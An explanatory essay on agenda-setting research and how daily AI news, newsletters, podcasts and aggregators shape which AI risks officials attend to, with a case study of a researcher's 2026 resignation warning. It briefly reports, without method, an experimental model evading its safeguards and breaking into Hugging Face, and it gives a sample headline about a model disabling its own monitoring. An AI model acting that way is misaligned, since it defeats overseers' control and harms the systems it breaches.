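# How daily AI news coverage shapes which risks decision-makers attend to

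## Background: news agendas, policy agendas and kinds of AI risk

Newspapers, broadcasters, podcasts, newsletters and aggregators (sites or newsletters that select, rank and link to other outlets' stories) publish AI news every day. Their audience includes decision-makers: legislators, executive officials, regulators and the staff who advise them. Researchers in communication and political science have studied for decades how news coverage and official attention affect each other. AI is a demanding case to study because it carries many different risks and no official has time to follow them all.

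The idea that daily coverage shapes which AI risks decision-makers attend to combines three claims: the coverage favours some risks over others, it reaches decision-makers, and it changes what they attend to. Each could be true without the others. Coverage might focus heavily on product launches, and every congressional office might read it, but it would not affect hearings if staff took their priorities from constituents or party leaders. Balanced coverage could still change what officials attend to.

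Critics also disagree about which way the coverage leans. A common complaint is that journalists dwell on products and races between companies and neglect slower-moving risks, while the opposite complaint is that they exaggerate catastrophe. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) gives some support to each. Piper and Pearman cite studies from before the arrival of chatbots that found far more coverage of productivity and efficiency than of governance or ethics. They also used language models to extract the implied lesson of 8,924 AI articles, published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. North American articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely than the rest to carry a cautionary lesson, but the gap fell to 5.0 points after adjustment for how negative the articles were overall. North American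 stories about AI were less often negative than the same outlets' stories about other things (33.1 against 40.8 per cent, by their model's estimate). Most of the gap therefore seems to reflect the negativity of North American news in general. These figures also leave the complaint about exaggeration largely untested, because a cautionary lesson can be about greed or bias rather than catastrophe.

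Judging whether coverage "favours" a risk requires something to compare the coverage with. In *AIDS in the 1980s*, Rogers, Dearing and Chang (1991) could compare news coverage of the epidemic with the number of cases that the US Centers for Disease Control had diagnosed. For fraud committed with AI, there are police reports and records of bank losses. Alignment risk, meaning harm from an AI system that pursues aims its developers or users did not intend, has no similar record because most of the harm that people fear lies in the future. Any judgement that coverage of it is too thin or too lurid therefore relies partly on a forecast.

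### Agendas and frames

In this literature, an agenda is a ranking of issues by attention. The media agenda ranks them by how much news coverage each receives. The public agenda ranks them by how many people consider each important, and pollsters often measure this by asking people to name the most important problem facing the country. The policy agenda ranks them by official attention in hearings, bills, speeches, inquiries and rules. McCombs, a founder of the field, describes the media agenda as the result of countless daily decisions by journalists and their supervisors, so the word "agenda" does not imply a plot. Measures differ between studies. Rogers and colleagues, for example, measured the policy agenda by annual federal funding for AIDS research and education, which reflects the results of official attention more than the attention itself.

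Agenda-setting is the influence of one agenda on another, such as the influence of news coverage on officials' priorities. It concerns which issues receive attention, while framing concerns which aspect of an issue a story selects and stresses. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, writes that a frame can define a problem, identify its cause, pass a moral judgement and suggest a remedy. In his example, the Cold War frame in American foreign news picked out certain civil wars as problems, blamed communist rebels, condemned their aggression and recommended support for the other side. What a frame omits can matter as much as what it includes, since readers seldom think of a missing remedy themselves.

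Entman illustrates the effect with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They described a disease expected to kill 600 people and offered a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble. When the certain option read "200 people will be saved", 72 per cent chose it, compared with 22 per cent when the same option read "400 people will die".

Scheufele and Tewksbury (2007), in *Framing, Agenda Setting, and Priming*, distinguish agenda-setting, which affects whether people think about an issue, from framing, which affects how they think about it. McCombs, however, has treated framing as a "second level" of agenda-setting, in which the news raises the prominence of an issue's attributes, and Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004), in *Agenda-Setting Research*, describe the field as having moved in that direction. Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar object that "framing" now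 overlaps with so many neighbouring ideas that it explains little. Their objection partly applies to AI news. Under a strict definition, a frame is a way of presenting the same content, so a story about a model's price and a story about its use in fraud differ in topic, not frame. Entman's looser definition, which also covers the selection of content, suits AI coverage better but blurs the border with agenda-setting.

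### The Chapel Hill study

The founding study of agenda-setting was conducted in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. McCombs and Shaw (1972), in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, interviewed 100 registered voters from five precincts. They chose only people who had not definitely decided how to vote, presuming that these voters would be the most open to campaign information. Interviewers asked each person to name the two or three main things the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. Over the same weeks, the researchers collected the output of nine newspapers, magazines and evening broadcasts, which together supplied almost all of the community's political news.

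Coders sorted both the voters' answers and the news into 15 categories, covering the key issues and other kinds of campaign news. They also separated major items, such as a front-page lead or a television report of at least 45 seconds, from minor ones. McCombs and Shaw then compared the emphasis each issue received in the news with the emphasis voters gave it. The correlation was +.967 for major items and +.979 for minor ones, where +1 is a perfect match.

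Those figures pool all nine sources. For single outlets, the correlation on major items ranged from .30 for *Time* and *Newsweek* to .96 for *The New York Times*. To check whether voters were simply absorbing their own side's message, McCombs and Shaw looked separately at the 45 respondents who leaned towards a candidate. In 18 of 24 comparisons, these voters' priorities matched the news as a whole better than they matched news about the favoured party.

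The study does not examine officials. In *A Failure to Communicate*, Wolfe, Jones and Baumgartner (2013) criticize the research tradition that the study began for focusing on the public and rarely tracing the effects of news through to policy.

### Measuring the match between two agendas

A standard way to compare two agendas is Spearman's rank correlation, which statisticians write as ρ (rho). Rank the same *n* issues on both agendas, take the difference *d* between each issue's two ranks, square the differences and add them up. If no ranks tie, then

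ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

A value of 1 means that the two orders are identical, −1 that one reverses the other, and 0 that they show no tendency to rise or fall together. Here is an invented example, with one year's news stories and legislative hearings on five AI risks:

| Risk | Stories | Media rank | Hearings | Policy rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | 400 | 1 | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Deepfake fraud | 300 | 2 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
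| AI-aided cyberattacks | 220 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Biased automated decisions | 90 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Alignment failures | 40 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 4)/(5 × 24) = 0.8.

That looks like strong agreement, but five issues are very few. Of the 120 possible orders of five items, 8 would produce a value of 0.8 or higher, so chance alone would do it about once in fifteen tries. Ranks also discard size. Job loss receives ten times as many stories as alignment failures in the table, and its rank would be the same if it led the list by a single story. Scheufele and Tewksbury note a long-standing criticism that agenda-setting research overrates correlations of this kind between broad categories. (Five untied ranks can only give values in steps of 0.1. McCombs and Shaw do not name their coefficient, and their .967 must come from a longer list, from tied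 ranks or from a different measure.)

### Why a match does not establish influence

ρ is still 0.8 if the two columns of ranks are swapped, so it can't show the direction of influence. At least two other explanations fit the same value.

Journalists may be following officials. Reporters take much of their policy news from government sources and tend to fit their coverage to the disputes among officials, a pattern political scientists call indexing. For example, a hearing on deepfakes produces stories about deepfakes. In a well-known set of interviews by the political scientist John Kingdon, Washington policy specialists said newspapers had little effect on their priorities. Wolfe and colleagues, applying the idea of indexing to these interviews, observe that the specialists were as likely to be the source of a story as its target.

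News coverage and policy attention may also both follow events. Violent crime in the United States rose quickly from the late 1960s, and press coverage, public concern and congressional attention rose with it. Wolfe and colleagues conclude that the news neither constructed the crime wave nor caused the shift in the policy agenda. But in their account, coverage, public attention and policymaking were reinforcing one another by the mid-1980s, and continued to do so after the crime rate had stopped rising. They therefore think "who leads whom" is often the wrong question.

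McCombs and Shaw acknowledged that their correlations did not prove media influence, but argued that it was still the most plausible explanation. Few voters ever saw a candidate in person, so they learned almost everything about the campaign from the news. The outlets could not have been matching their coverage to local tastes, since five of the nine were national and none of the others came from Chapel Hill. The argument is good for undecided voters but much weaker for decision-makers, who have agency briefings, lobbyists, expert witnesses and the developers, and who may hear of a problem well before a reporter does. Showing influence on decision-makers requires experiments, or time series that show whose attention shifted first.

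### What AI stories are about

Two frames and three kinds of risk cover much of what appears in AI news. The headlines below are invented.

| Category | Content | Sample headline |
|---|---|---|
| Product frame | AI as a series of releases, features, prices and benchmark scores | "New coding assistant tops rankings at half the price" |
| Race frame | AI as a contest between companies or countries, with leaders and laggards | "Chinese lab closes in on American rivals" |
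| Misuse risk | Harm by people who use AI for fraud, attacks, abuse or manipulation | "Gang cloned executive's voice to steal $4 million" |
| Alignment risk | Harm from a system that pursues aims nobody intended | "Model switched off its own monitoring in safety test" |
| Social or economic harm | Harm that spreads through ordinary use, such as lost jobs or unfair decisions | "Call centres shed a fifth of staff after adopting chatbots" |

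The race frame resembles an older one in election reporting. In McCombs and Shaw's 1968 sample, 47 per cent of major items dealt with campaign events and analysis, including each candidate's chances, and 37 per cent dealt with issues. Entman's four functions of framing suggest why the race frame might matter to an official. Speed is the obvious remedy if the problem is that a rival is ahead, whereas testing or delay is more likely if the problem is a model that switches off its monitoring.

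Frames and risks are different things, so one story can contain both. The headline "Start-up overtakes rivals with model that helped testers write malware" covers a release, a contest and a misuse risk. Researchers who give each story a single label must choose among these, while those who allow several labels get shares that add up to more than 100 per cent. Two careful studies of the same newspapers can therefore produce different estimates of how much attention misuse receives.

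Other classifications divide the subject differently. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, use the categories of the MIT Risk Repository, a synthesis of 56 earlier taxonomies. Two of these, "Malicious Actors & Misuse" and "Socioeconomic & Environmental", are close to two of the rows above. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people make sense of AI, mentions a scheme with four narratives: existential risk, effective accelerationism (the case for developing AI as fast as possible), immediate societal risks and balanced risks. That scheme sorts stories largely by outlook. Existential risk would include both an engineered pandemic, which is a case of misuse, and a system that escapes human control, which is a failure of alignment.

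### Slow risks in a daily medium

News values are the qualities that make journalists more likely to select an event. In *The Structure of Foreign News*, Galtung and Ruge (1965) proposed twelve. The first was frequency, meaning that a newspaper is more likely to report an event if it unfolds in about the time between issues. A murder happens between one edition and the next, while a dam takes years to build and goes unnoticed until the day of its inauguration. Galtung and Ruge also expected journalists to prefer events that were unexpected, negative or attributable to particular people. They expected this last preference partly because a single interview can be enough for a story about a person, while a story about a social structure takes many interviews and some data.

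Harcup and O'Neill (2017), in *What Is News?*, looked for news values in 711 lead stories from ten British newspapers in November 2014. Bad news was the most common, appearing in 442 stories, followed by surprise in 345. Their revised list of fifteen news values adds conflict as a separate value, along with exclusivity and the likelihood that readers will share a story.

Because counts like these cover only what editors printed, not what they passed over, they can't show whether surprise got a story into the paper or is simply common among events. *International News*, a critique in the *Journal of Peace Research*, similarly faulted early tests of Galtung and Ruge's theory for neglecting data from outside the media, and added that the theory as a whole might be impossible to disprove. The frequency argument is more secure than the full list because it follows from the publishing schedule.

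AIDS, a slow and deadly problem, received no major coverage in the American media until about four years after the first scientific account appeared on 5 June 1981. Rogers and colleagues observe that scientists keep working on a problem until they have resolved it, whereas news coverage stops when new information runs out. Most issues stay in the news for about a month or less, and an old issue returns only when something new allows editors to recast it. AIDS stayed in the news for years after 1985 partly because sub-issues such as civil rights, children with the disease and biomedical research gained and lost attention in turn.

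The same pressures favour some AI risks over others. A voice-cloning theft has a victim, a culprit, a sum of money and a date. The gradual loss of entry-level jobs has none of these on most days, though an employment report or a round of layoffs can supply a date. Negativity makes every kind of risk more newsworthy, but slow risks still lose out on frequency, so the same newsroom habits could produce alarming coverage of sudden harms and thin coverage of gradual ones. Slower publications correct some of this, as Galtung and Ruge said of weeklies and quarterlies, and a weekly newsletter may have room for a trend that a daily reporter cannot use. Alignment risk has few dated events of its own, and evidence about it builds up across many experiments. One fixed occasion for reporting it is the release of a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks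 and safeguards. News about the risk then has to compete with news about the product.

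## Who produces daily AI news and how a story travels

The space an alignment story gets depends partly on who publishes it. TBPN, a live talk show about technology, runs for three hours every weekday. A specialist newsletter can spend a whole issue on one document, and the front page of Hacker News, a link-sharing site, changes order throughout the day. The table sorts the producers of daily AI news into six kinds. Some organizations belong in more than one row. Axios, for example, employs beat reporters (journalists who cover one subject or institution full-time) and also sends newsletters to people who work on policy.

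| Kind of outlet | Examples | Usual rhythm | What it selects for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-market AI newsletters | The Rundown AI, TLDR AI | Most weekdays | New models and tools, funding, tips for using AI at work |
| Specialist and safety newsletters | Don't Worry About the Vase, Import AI, Blood in the Machine | Weekly or several times a week | Research, system cards, arguments about policy and power |
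| Insider podcasts | TBPN, All-In, Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, The a16z Show | From every weekday to about weekly | The views of founders, investors and researchers |
| Aggregators | Techmeme, Hacker News | Continuous | Whatever editors or voters rate highest that day |
| Beat reporters | Staff of the Associated Press, Reuters, Axios, CyberScoop | As news breaks | New facts, documents and interviews |
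| Policy newsletters | Politico, Axios, Punchbowl News | Every weekday, some more often | What lawmakers and officials are about to do |

### Outlets and their audiences

Mass-market newsletters present AI as something their readers will use. An issue typically has a few short items on models, tools and funding rounds, so an alignment finding is most likely to appear when it accompanies a release. Publishers advertise subscriber counts in the hundreds of thousands or millions, but those counts include people who never open the email.

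Specialist newsletters have fewer readers and much more space. Zvi Mowshowitz goes through new system cards at length in *Don't Worry About the Vase*, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarizes research papers in *Import AI*. Other specialists care little about alignment. Brian Merchant, for example, uses *Blood in the Machine* to attack technology companies for what they are already doing. Some newsletters are written for journalists. In *14 must-read newsletters about AI for journalists*, Kunova (2026) recommends a newsletter of selected links and commentary by Ole Reissmann, director of AI at the German publisher SPIEGEL Group. It covers AI in newsrooms, so it keeps reporters up to date on AI as a tool for their work more than on its wider risks.

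Podcasts have the closest ties to the people who build and finance AI. TBPN's hosts, John Coogan and Jordi Hays, came from start-ups, not journalism, and bang a gong to celebrate funding rounds. In April 2026 the show had about 345,000 followers on X and 74,000 on YouTube, according to Michigan Public's *Why OpenAI bought 'SportsCenter for Silicon Valley'* (2026). That is a small audience for a daily programme, but it includes founders, wealthy investors and executives. One of them is Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which had just bought the show. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews researchers about technical questions, had more than 1.4 million YouTube subscribers by December 2026, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Autonomous agents*. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has committed billions of dollars to AI start-ups, produces *The a16z Show*. Four investors host *All-In*,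 which is marketed as the world's number one podcast.

These shows do cover alignment failures. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an experimental model had evaded its safeguards and broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-source AI models and data. Lawmakers from both parties called for investigations. Patel was more interested in how the agents had turned an internal system into a message board, and compared this to Philip II's assembly of the Macedonian army. On TBPN, Hays said that fear creates openings for commercial solutions. A count of alignment stories would include both episodes, although neither presented the breach mainly as a problem for government.

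*All-In* also has many other subjects to cover. Its summary of one episode from late August 2026 includes a robot Olympics, Nvidia's earnings, state bankruptcies, the war in Ukraine and a cancer vaccine.

Beat reporters need a new fact for each story, and their beat affects which one they look for. A cybersecurity reporter will start with a breach, while a congressional reporter will start with the reaction to it. The beat has the most influence at policy newsletters. Punchbowl News, for example, concentrates on the leaders of Congress, so it is unlikely to cover a technical finding that isn't tied to a bill, hearing or dispute.

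### How aggregators rank stories

Aggregators select from what other outlets have already selected. Hacker News, which the start-up investor Y Combinator runs, leaves most of the choice to its users, who submit links and vote for them with points. A commonly cited rule for the order of its front page is

score = (points − 1) / (hours + 2)^1.8

where *hours* is the time since someone submitted the story. Subtracting 1 removes the submitter's own vote, and adding 2 stops brand-new stories from having enormous scores. The exponent of 1.8 makes the penalty for age grow faster than age itself.

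A story with 300 points after three hours scores 299 / 5^1.8, or 299 / 18.1, which is about 16.5. A story with 1,200 points after a day scores 1,199 / 26^1.8, or 1,199 / 352, which is about 3.4. The newer story therefore ranks well above one with four times its points, and the older story would need about 5,800 points to match it. If the newer story gains no more votes, its score will halve in the next two hours and twenty minutes.

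This equation expresses Galtung and Ruge's frequency argument. One extra vote adds about 0.055 to a story's score when the story is three hours old, but only 0.003 when it is twenty-four hours old. People who read a long safety report before voting for it therefore vote when each vote adds little, whereas anyone can judge a headline about a price cut immediately.

The rule is a simplification. Paul Graham, who created the site, published an early version of its code, in which the numerator is (points − 1)^0.8. With that change the two scores become about 5.3 and 0.8, so the newer story's lead grows. In the site's FAQ, the operators confirm only that they divide points by a power of age. They say rank also depends on flags from users, adjustments for particular sites and accounts, decisions by moderators, and software that demotes overheated discussions. That software could matter for alignment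 stories, since a thread about the odds of human extinction is likely to become heated and may sink faster than it would based on votes and age alone.

Techmeme, a technology news aggregator read by people in the industry and the press, relies mainly on editors. Gabe Rivera launched it in 2005 as an automated site and added editors a few years later. They choose the lead link for each story, write many of the headlines and group other outlets' coverage underneath. An editor can keep an important story near the top even when its traffic is modest, which a formula based on votes and age cannot do. But an editor who rewrites a headline also reframes the story for anyone who reads only the headline. The site also shows how many outlets have picked up a story, so reporters can see what their competitors think is worth covering.

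### How outlets take topics from one another

Researchers call one outlet's influence on another's agenda "intermedia agenda-setting." In a study of American coverage of cocaine in 1986, Stephen Reese and Lucig Danielian found that *The New York Times* tended to lead and that other outlets, including the television networks, tended to follow. Editors follow competitors because a rival's story is easily obtained evidence that a subject matters, and seeing it makes them ask why their own newsroom doesn't have it. Commentators, such as podcast hosts, depend even more on other outlets because they need stories to comment on.

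A leader of the 1980s press is a poor guide to technology news, where the first account is often a post by someone involved. The usual way to test who leads is to count each outlet's daily stories on an issue and fit an equation such as

B(today) = a + b × B(yesterday) + c × A(yesterday)

where A and B are the counts for two outlets. If *c* is clearly above zero, coverage in A helps predict coverage in B beyond what B's own past would predict. Even then, A may simply be quicker to react to events that both outlets would have covered anyway. Daily counts are also too coarse for a story that spreads within hours.

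Syndication makes such counts even harder to interpret. News agencies sell or share their reports, and one report can appear on hundreds of sites. *Newsday*, a newspaper on Long Island, ran the Associated Press's account of a researcher's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026, and the Canadian broadcaster BNN Bloomberg ran a Reuters report on the political reaction. The NPR article with TBPN's audience figures appeared on the website of a Michigan radio station. A database would record each copy as another story, although an editor's decision to reprint a report is much smaller than a reporter's decision to write one.

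### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On Tuesday 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that "the people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade.

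Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure of competition, but did not call it fake. He said researchers see the hazards and carry on because they expect a rival to move faster if they stop. He also objected to private companies making such a decision alone. Unlike the race frame, which treats a rival's lead as the problem, Coxon treated the race itself as the problem, a view that favors restraint.

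By the next morning Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger personally estimated the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10 per cent, and added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The second statement was arguably more useful to a policymaker because it described the state of the work rather than making a forecast, but the forecast travelled further. A few hours after Stanciuc's article, Axios founders VandeHei and Allen (2026) published *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. The story led with a phrase from Hubinger's reply, and its headline did not mention Coxon's complaint about competition.

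The general press covered the resignation the same day. Newsday's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), the Associated Press report, kept Coxon's complaint about responsibility in its first sentence. It discussed the resignation alongside the summer's breaches, the contest with China and the two companies' plans to sell shares to the public. By its account, the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight. Few news organizations could have reached so many people so quickly, which complicates the idea of a chain running from insiders to the public. The story broke on X, which also provided much of the audience, and the press added context and official reaction.

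Small wording changes altered the claim as it spread. Coxon had written of "the people building AI" without saying how many of them he meant. The Associated Press attributed the belief to "some" people working on AI. Four days after the post, Merchant (2026) wrote in *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'* that Coxon had attributed it to almost everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic. Readers of the two reports would come away with different impressions of how widespread the worry was among people working on AI.

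The word "whistleblower" changed the story more. Mills (2026) used it in the headline of an interview with Coxon, published in *Scoop* on the evening of 9 September. The interview gave readers some reason to trust him. He had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested, although he still held equity in OpenAI. But a whistleblower ordinarily reveals wrongdoing, and Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about what pressure to race would lead to, so the article contained a prediction and an argument rather than a disclosure.

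### Officials cite the story

Elected officials responded within a day. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont who already favoured AI regulation, endorsed Coxon's concerns on 9 September and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, used the warnings in a letter to Altman that opened an investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, linked both Coxon's and Hubinger's posts to the inquiry. (Kapko dates the letter to Tuesday, but the file carries the date of 9 September, which fits better with its references to the posts.)

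Hawley's official letter also presents one person's estimate as one shared by three experts. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which broke the news of the letter, quotes Hawley attributing the estimate of more than 10 per cent to "three Anthropic researchers", but Stanciuc and Kapko both report it as Hubinger's own belief. Other employees had publicly agreed with Coxon, but agreeing that the danger is real does not commit them to a number.

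The resignation probably did not cause the investigation. Hawley cited OpenAI's recently released report on the breach as the reason for it, and the letter contained 16 questions and a long list of document requests, which a senator's staff could hardly have prepared overnight. The staff were probably already working on the breach and added the warnings because that week's news had made them familiar. If so, coverage changed how Hawley justified attention to alignment risk, and perhaps widened the inquiry, but did not put the subject on Hawley's agenda.

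By 10 September, coverage had shifted to who was alarmed by the warning and who was not. Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, reported that researchers backed the warning and the Pentagon rejected it. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) and the Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026), appeared the next day. Conflict gives reporters something to write about when the underlying claim has not changed, and it gives officials a reason to take a position. Lawmakers' statements produced stories, and other lawmakers learned from those stories that their colleagues were speaking, so by the end of the week neither the press nor Congress was clearly leading the other.

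### *All-In* changes the frame

*All-In* released its episode on 11 September, three days after Coxon's post, under the title "AI Kills Everybody or Doomer Psyop?" ("Doomer" is a dismissive word for someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe, and "psyop", short for "psychological operation", means a covert campaign to manipulate opinion.) The general press, Sanders and Hawley had already drawn attention to the warning, so the hosts' contribution was a different account of what it was.

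David Sacks, a co-host who had been President Trump's AI adviser and remained close to him, said the media were calling Coxon a whistleblower, but "what evidence has he brought forward that we didn't have?" That was a fair question about the label, and Coxon's own interview with Mills supports it. But Sacks did not answer Coxon's argument about competition, which didn't rely on secret evidence. Another host, Chamath Palihapitiya, suggested that Coxon belonged to a broad effort to sink the industry, and Jason Calacanis wondered whether he was a "rogue agent". Sacks said the groups supposedly behind the effort wanted a federal department of AI. In Entman's terms, the hosts had replaced every part of the frame. The problem was now a campaign, the culprits were its organizers, and the remedy was to resist regulation.

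According to *All-In*'s own summary, Palihapitiya had already questioned the "AI doom narrative" in an episode dated 21 August, during a discussion of regulatory capture, the process by which companies bend rules to their own advantage. The hosts, who treated the warning as a threat to the industry, fitted Coxon into a story they had been telling for at least three weeks, much as a newsroom returns to an old issue when a new event allows it. On 12 September, Merchant reframed the same warning from the opposite political direction, arguing that AI would not exterminate humanity but that the fear might strengthen opposition to what large technology companies were already doing. Neither *All-In* nor Merchant spent much effort on whether alignment research was on track, which was the part of Hubinger's reply that experts could best assess.

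ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reported that on 14 September Trump called AI risks a "hoax" and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "SICK conspiracy". The same day, at a podcast's conference in Los Angeles, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, interrupted a live interview to take a call from the president. Trump repeated the charge over speakerphone to thousands of executives and investors, and promised that robots would not take over.

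The resemblance between the two frames doesn't establish that the podcast gave the president the idea. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) describes Trump as adding personal grievances to an account that was already taking hold among allies in Silicon Valley. Trump had opposed AI regulation from the start and had called many other things hoaxes, including the Russia investigation and climate change. Sacks could also reach the president without a podcast. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks had direct access to Trump and co-chaired the president's science council, and that David Friedberg, another of the hosts, was a member of it. When the same people advise an official in private and talk to the public every week, the timing of an episode can't show whether the broadcast or a private conversation influenced the official. A White House spokesperson told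 Basu that Trump listens to a variety of experts.

The label that Sacks had mocked proved useful to Julie Menin, Speaker of the New York City Council. The Council was considering a package of AI bills, and Menin had urged AI whistleblowers to come forward. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported on 5 October that Coxon would testify that day at Menin's request, alongside representatives of some of the largest AI companies.

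## Who supplies and pays for the coverage

Coxon's resignation took little work to report because he had already announced it on X and explained his reasons. Much AI news begins with someone other than a reporter doing part of the work, more often a company's press officer than a disillusioned researcher. AI companies, their investors, and philanthropists who worry about AI risk all have a stake in the subject, and they fund some of the coverage.

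### Information subsidies

In 1982 the communication scholar Oscar Gandy popularized the term "information subsidy" for ready-made material that makes a story cheaper to produce. A source pays to prepare the material and gives it to a reporter for free, hoping to influence what the reporter writes about.

Suppose an AI company wants coverage of a new tool for hospitals. A week before the announcement, its press officer offers a reporter a briefing under embargo, which means the reporter agrees not to publish before a set time. The reporter also gets half an hour with the chief executive and a login to try the tool. This help lets the reporter have an article ready when the embargo ends. Otherwise, the reporter would first hear of the tool on the day of the announcement and would have to find someone who understood it while competitors were already publishing.

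The reporter can still be critical and can call an outside expert, although few outsiders will have used the tool. But the company has already chosen the subject. If the subsidized article takes three hours and an investigation of faulty hospital software takes sixty, an editor can get twenty subsidized articles for the same reporting time as one investigation. A subsidy can therefore change the media agenda without making anyone less critical of the product.

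Press officers usually brief several outlets at once, especially on launch days. According to SAN's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening*, anyone who opens three news sites after a new model comes out will probably find much the same story on each. Officials also make reporters' work easier by giving them advance copies of letters and bills.

Companies sometimes supply news about risks in the same way. In August 2026 OpenAI told Axios before anyone else that it was slowing the release of its Astra model, which it had found to pose potentially critical cybersecurity risks. OpenAI chose the outlet and the timing, but Axios framed the decision as a contest in its headline, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The article contrasted the decision with Anthropic's statement that its own most capable models would need no pause if it followed the safeguards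 in a 186-page report. Readers therefore learned about a model safety decision partly as news about which company was more cautious. Outsiders also could not test OpenAI's finding, because OpenAI had not released the model.

### Whose voices reach the news

*An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018), the best-known measurement of companies' part in AI news, is now eight years old. It analysed eight months of reporting by six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60 per cent of the articles focused on new industry products, announcements and initiatives, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. People from industry made up 33 per cent of the sources, almost twice as many as academics.

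Companies made up a third of the sources quoted but prompted well over half of the articles, so they influenced what reporters wrote about more than whom they quoted. This fits the way subsidies work. Brennen and his co-authors also found that the coverage presented AI mainly as a private commercial matter and played down what governments might do about it. An official who relied on it would have learned much more about companies' products than about the decisions governments faced. Coverage varied to some extent with an outlet's politics, with right-leaning outlets stressing economics and geopolitics and left-leaning ones stressing ethics and discrimination.

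In *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (2025), Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker studied who interprets AI for newspaper readers. They collected 2,594 articles from one quality newspaper and one tabloid in each of the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland. Eleven trained coders found an interpretation of AI in 1,588 of the articles and noted who voiced each one. Journalists voiced 62.6 per cent of the interpretations, business people 13.4 per cent and scientists 11.5 per cent. Politicians voiced only 3.2 per cent.

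The large share attributed to journalists may include claims that came from companies. If a reporter hears in a company briefing that a tool will save nurses an hour a day, and repeats the claim without quotation marks, a coder will record it as the journalist's own view. Counts of speakers are therefore likely to miss the most successful information subsidies, in which reporters present company-supplied material as their own.

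Zai and colleagues also had software do the counting, and it gave a very different picture, with politicians on 32.8 per cent and journalists on 14.6. The software counted the people and organizations that appeared as the subject of a sentence, whether or not they were interpreting AI, and reporters seldom name themselves. The hand count is the better guide to who explains AI to readers. (The paper reports no significant difference between the two sets of shares, giving a chi-squared value of 56.2 with 7 degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.22. A value that large actually implies a p-value far below 0.001, so the difference is very unlikely to be chance.)

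Both methods linked certain speakers to certain frames. Business people tended to appear in articles about economic consequences. Politicians appeared in those too, and in articles about regulation and responsibility, which the researchers call the public accountability frame. Scientists tended to appear in articles about technical uncertainty and in those with the "boon and bane" frame, which presents AI as either salvation or catastrophe. In the hand count, members of civil society, such as campaigners and ordinary citizens, were the most critical, while politicians and business people were the most euphoric. The ethics and morality frame was the rarest of the researchers' six frames.

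Quoting more executives could lead to more stories about economics, but the link could just as well run the other way, because a reporter who has decided to write about economics will call an executive. Zai and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, suggesting that journalists ask each group to comment on its own field. If they are right, adding critics to reporters' contact lists would change the coverage less than giving reporters a reason to write about something else.

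### Whether industry's share has changed

The articles that Zai and colleagues collected end on 17 November 2022, less than two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The evidence since then is more limited. In *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, Barakat (2024) examined a sample of *New York Times* articles from January to March 2024 and found that 67 per cent of the people quoted worked in the commercial technology industry. Of all the people mentioned, 61 per cent worked in that industry and only 3.5 per cent in civil society organizations. Barakat also noticed that reporters called company employees "AI experts" but described a Berkeley professor as an "outside expert".

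German newspapers looked less one-sided. *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, a study of ten of them covering November 2022 to April 2024, found that scientists and business people appeared most often. But practical business knowledge was more common than scientific knowledge of how the technology works.

The table compares the available figures. The shares from Zai and colleagues exclude journalists to make them more comparable with the other two sets.

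| Study | Coverage | Unit counted | Industry share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brennen, Howard and Nielsen | Six British outlets over eight months, published 2018 | Sources | 33% |
| Zai and colleagues, by hand | Eight newspapers in four countries, 2020–22 | Interpretations of AI | 36% |
| Zai and colleagues, by software | The same newspapers | Subjects of sentences | 22% |
| Barakat | *The New York Times*, early 2024 | People quoted | 67% |

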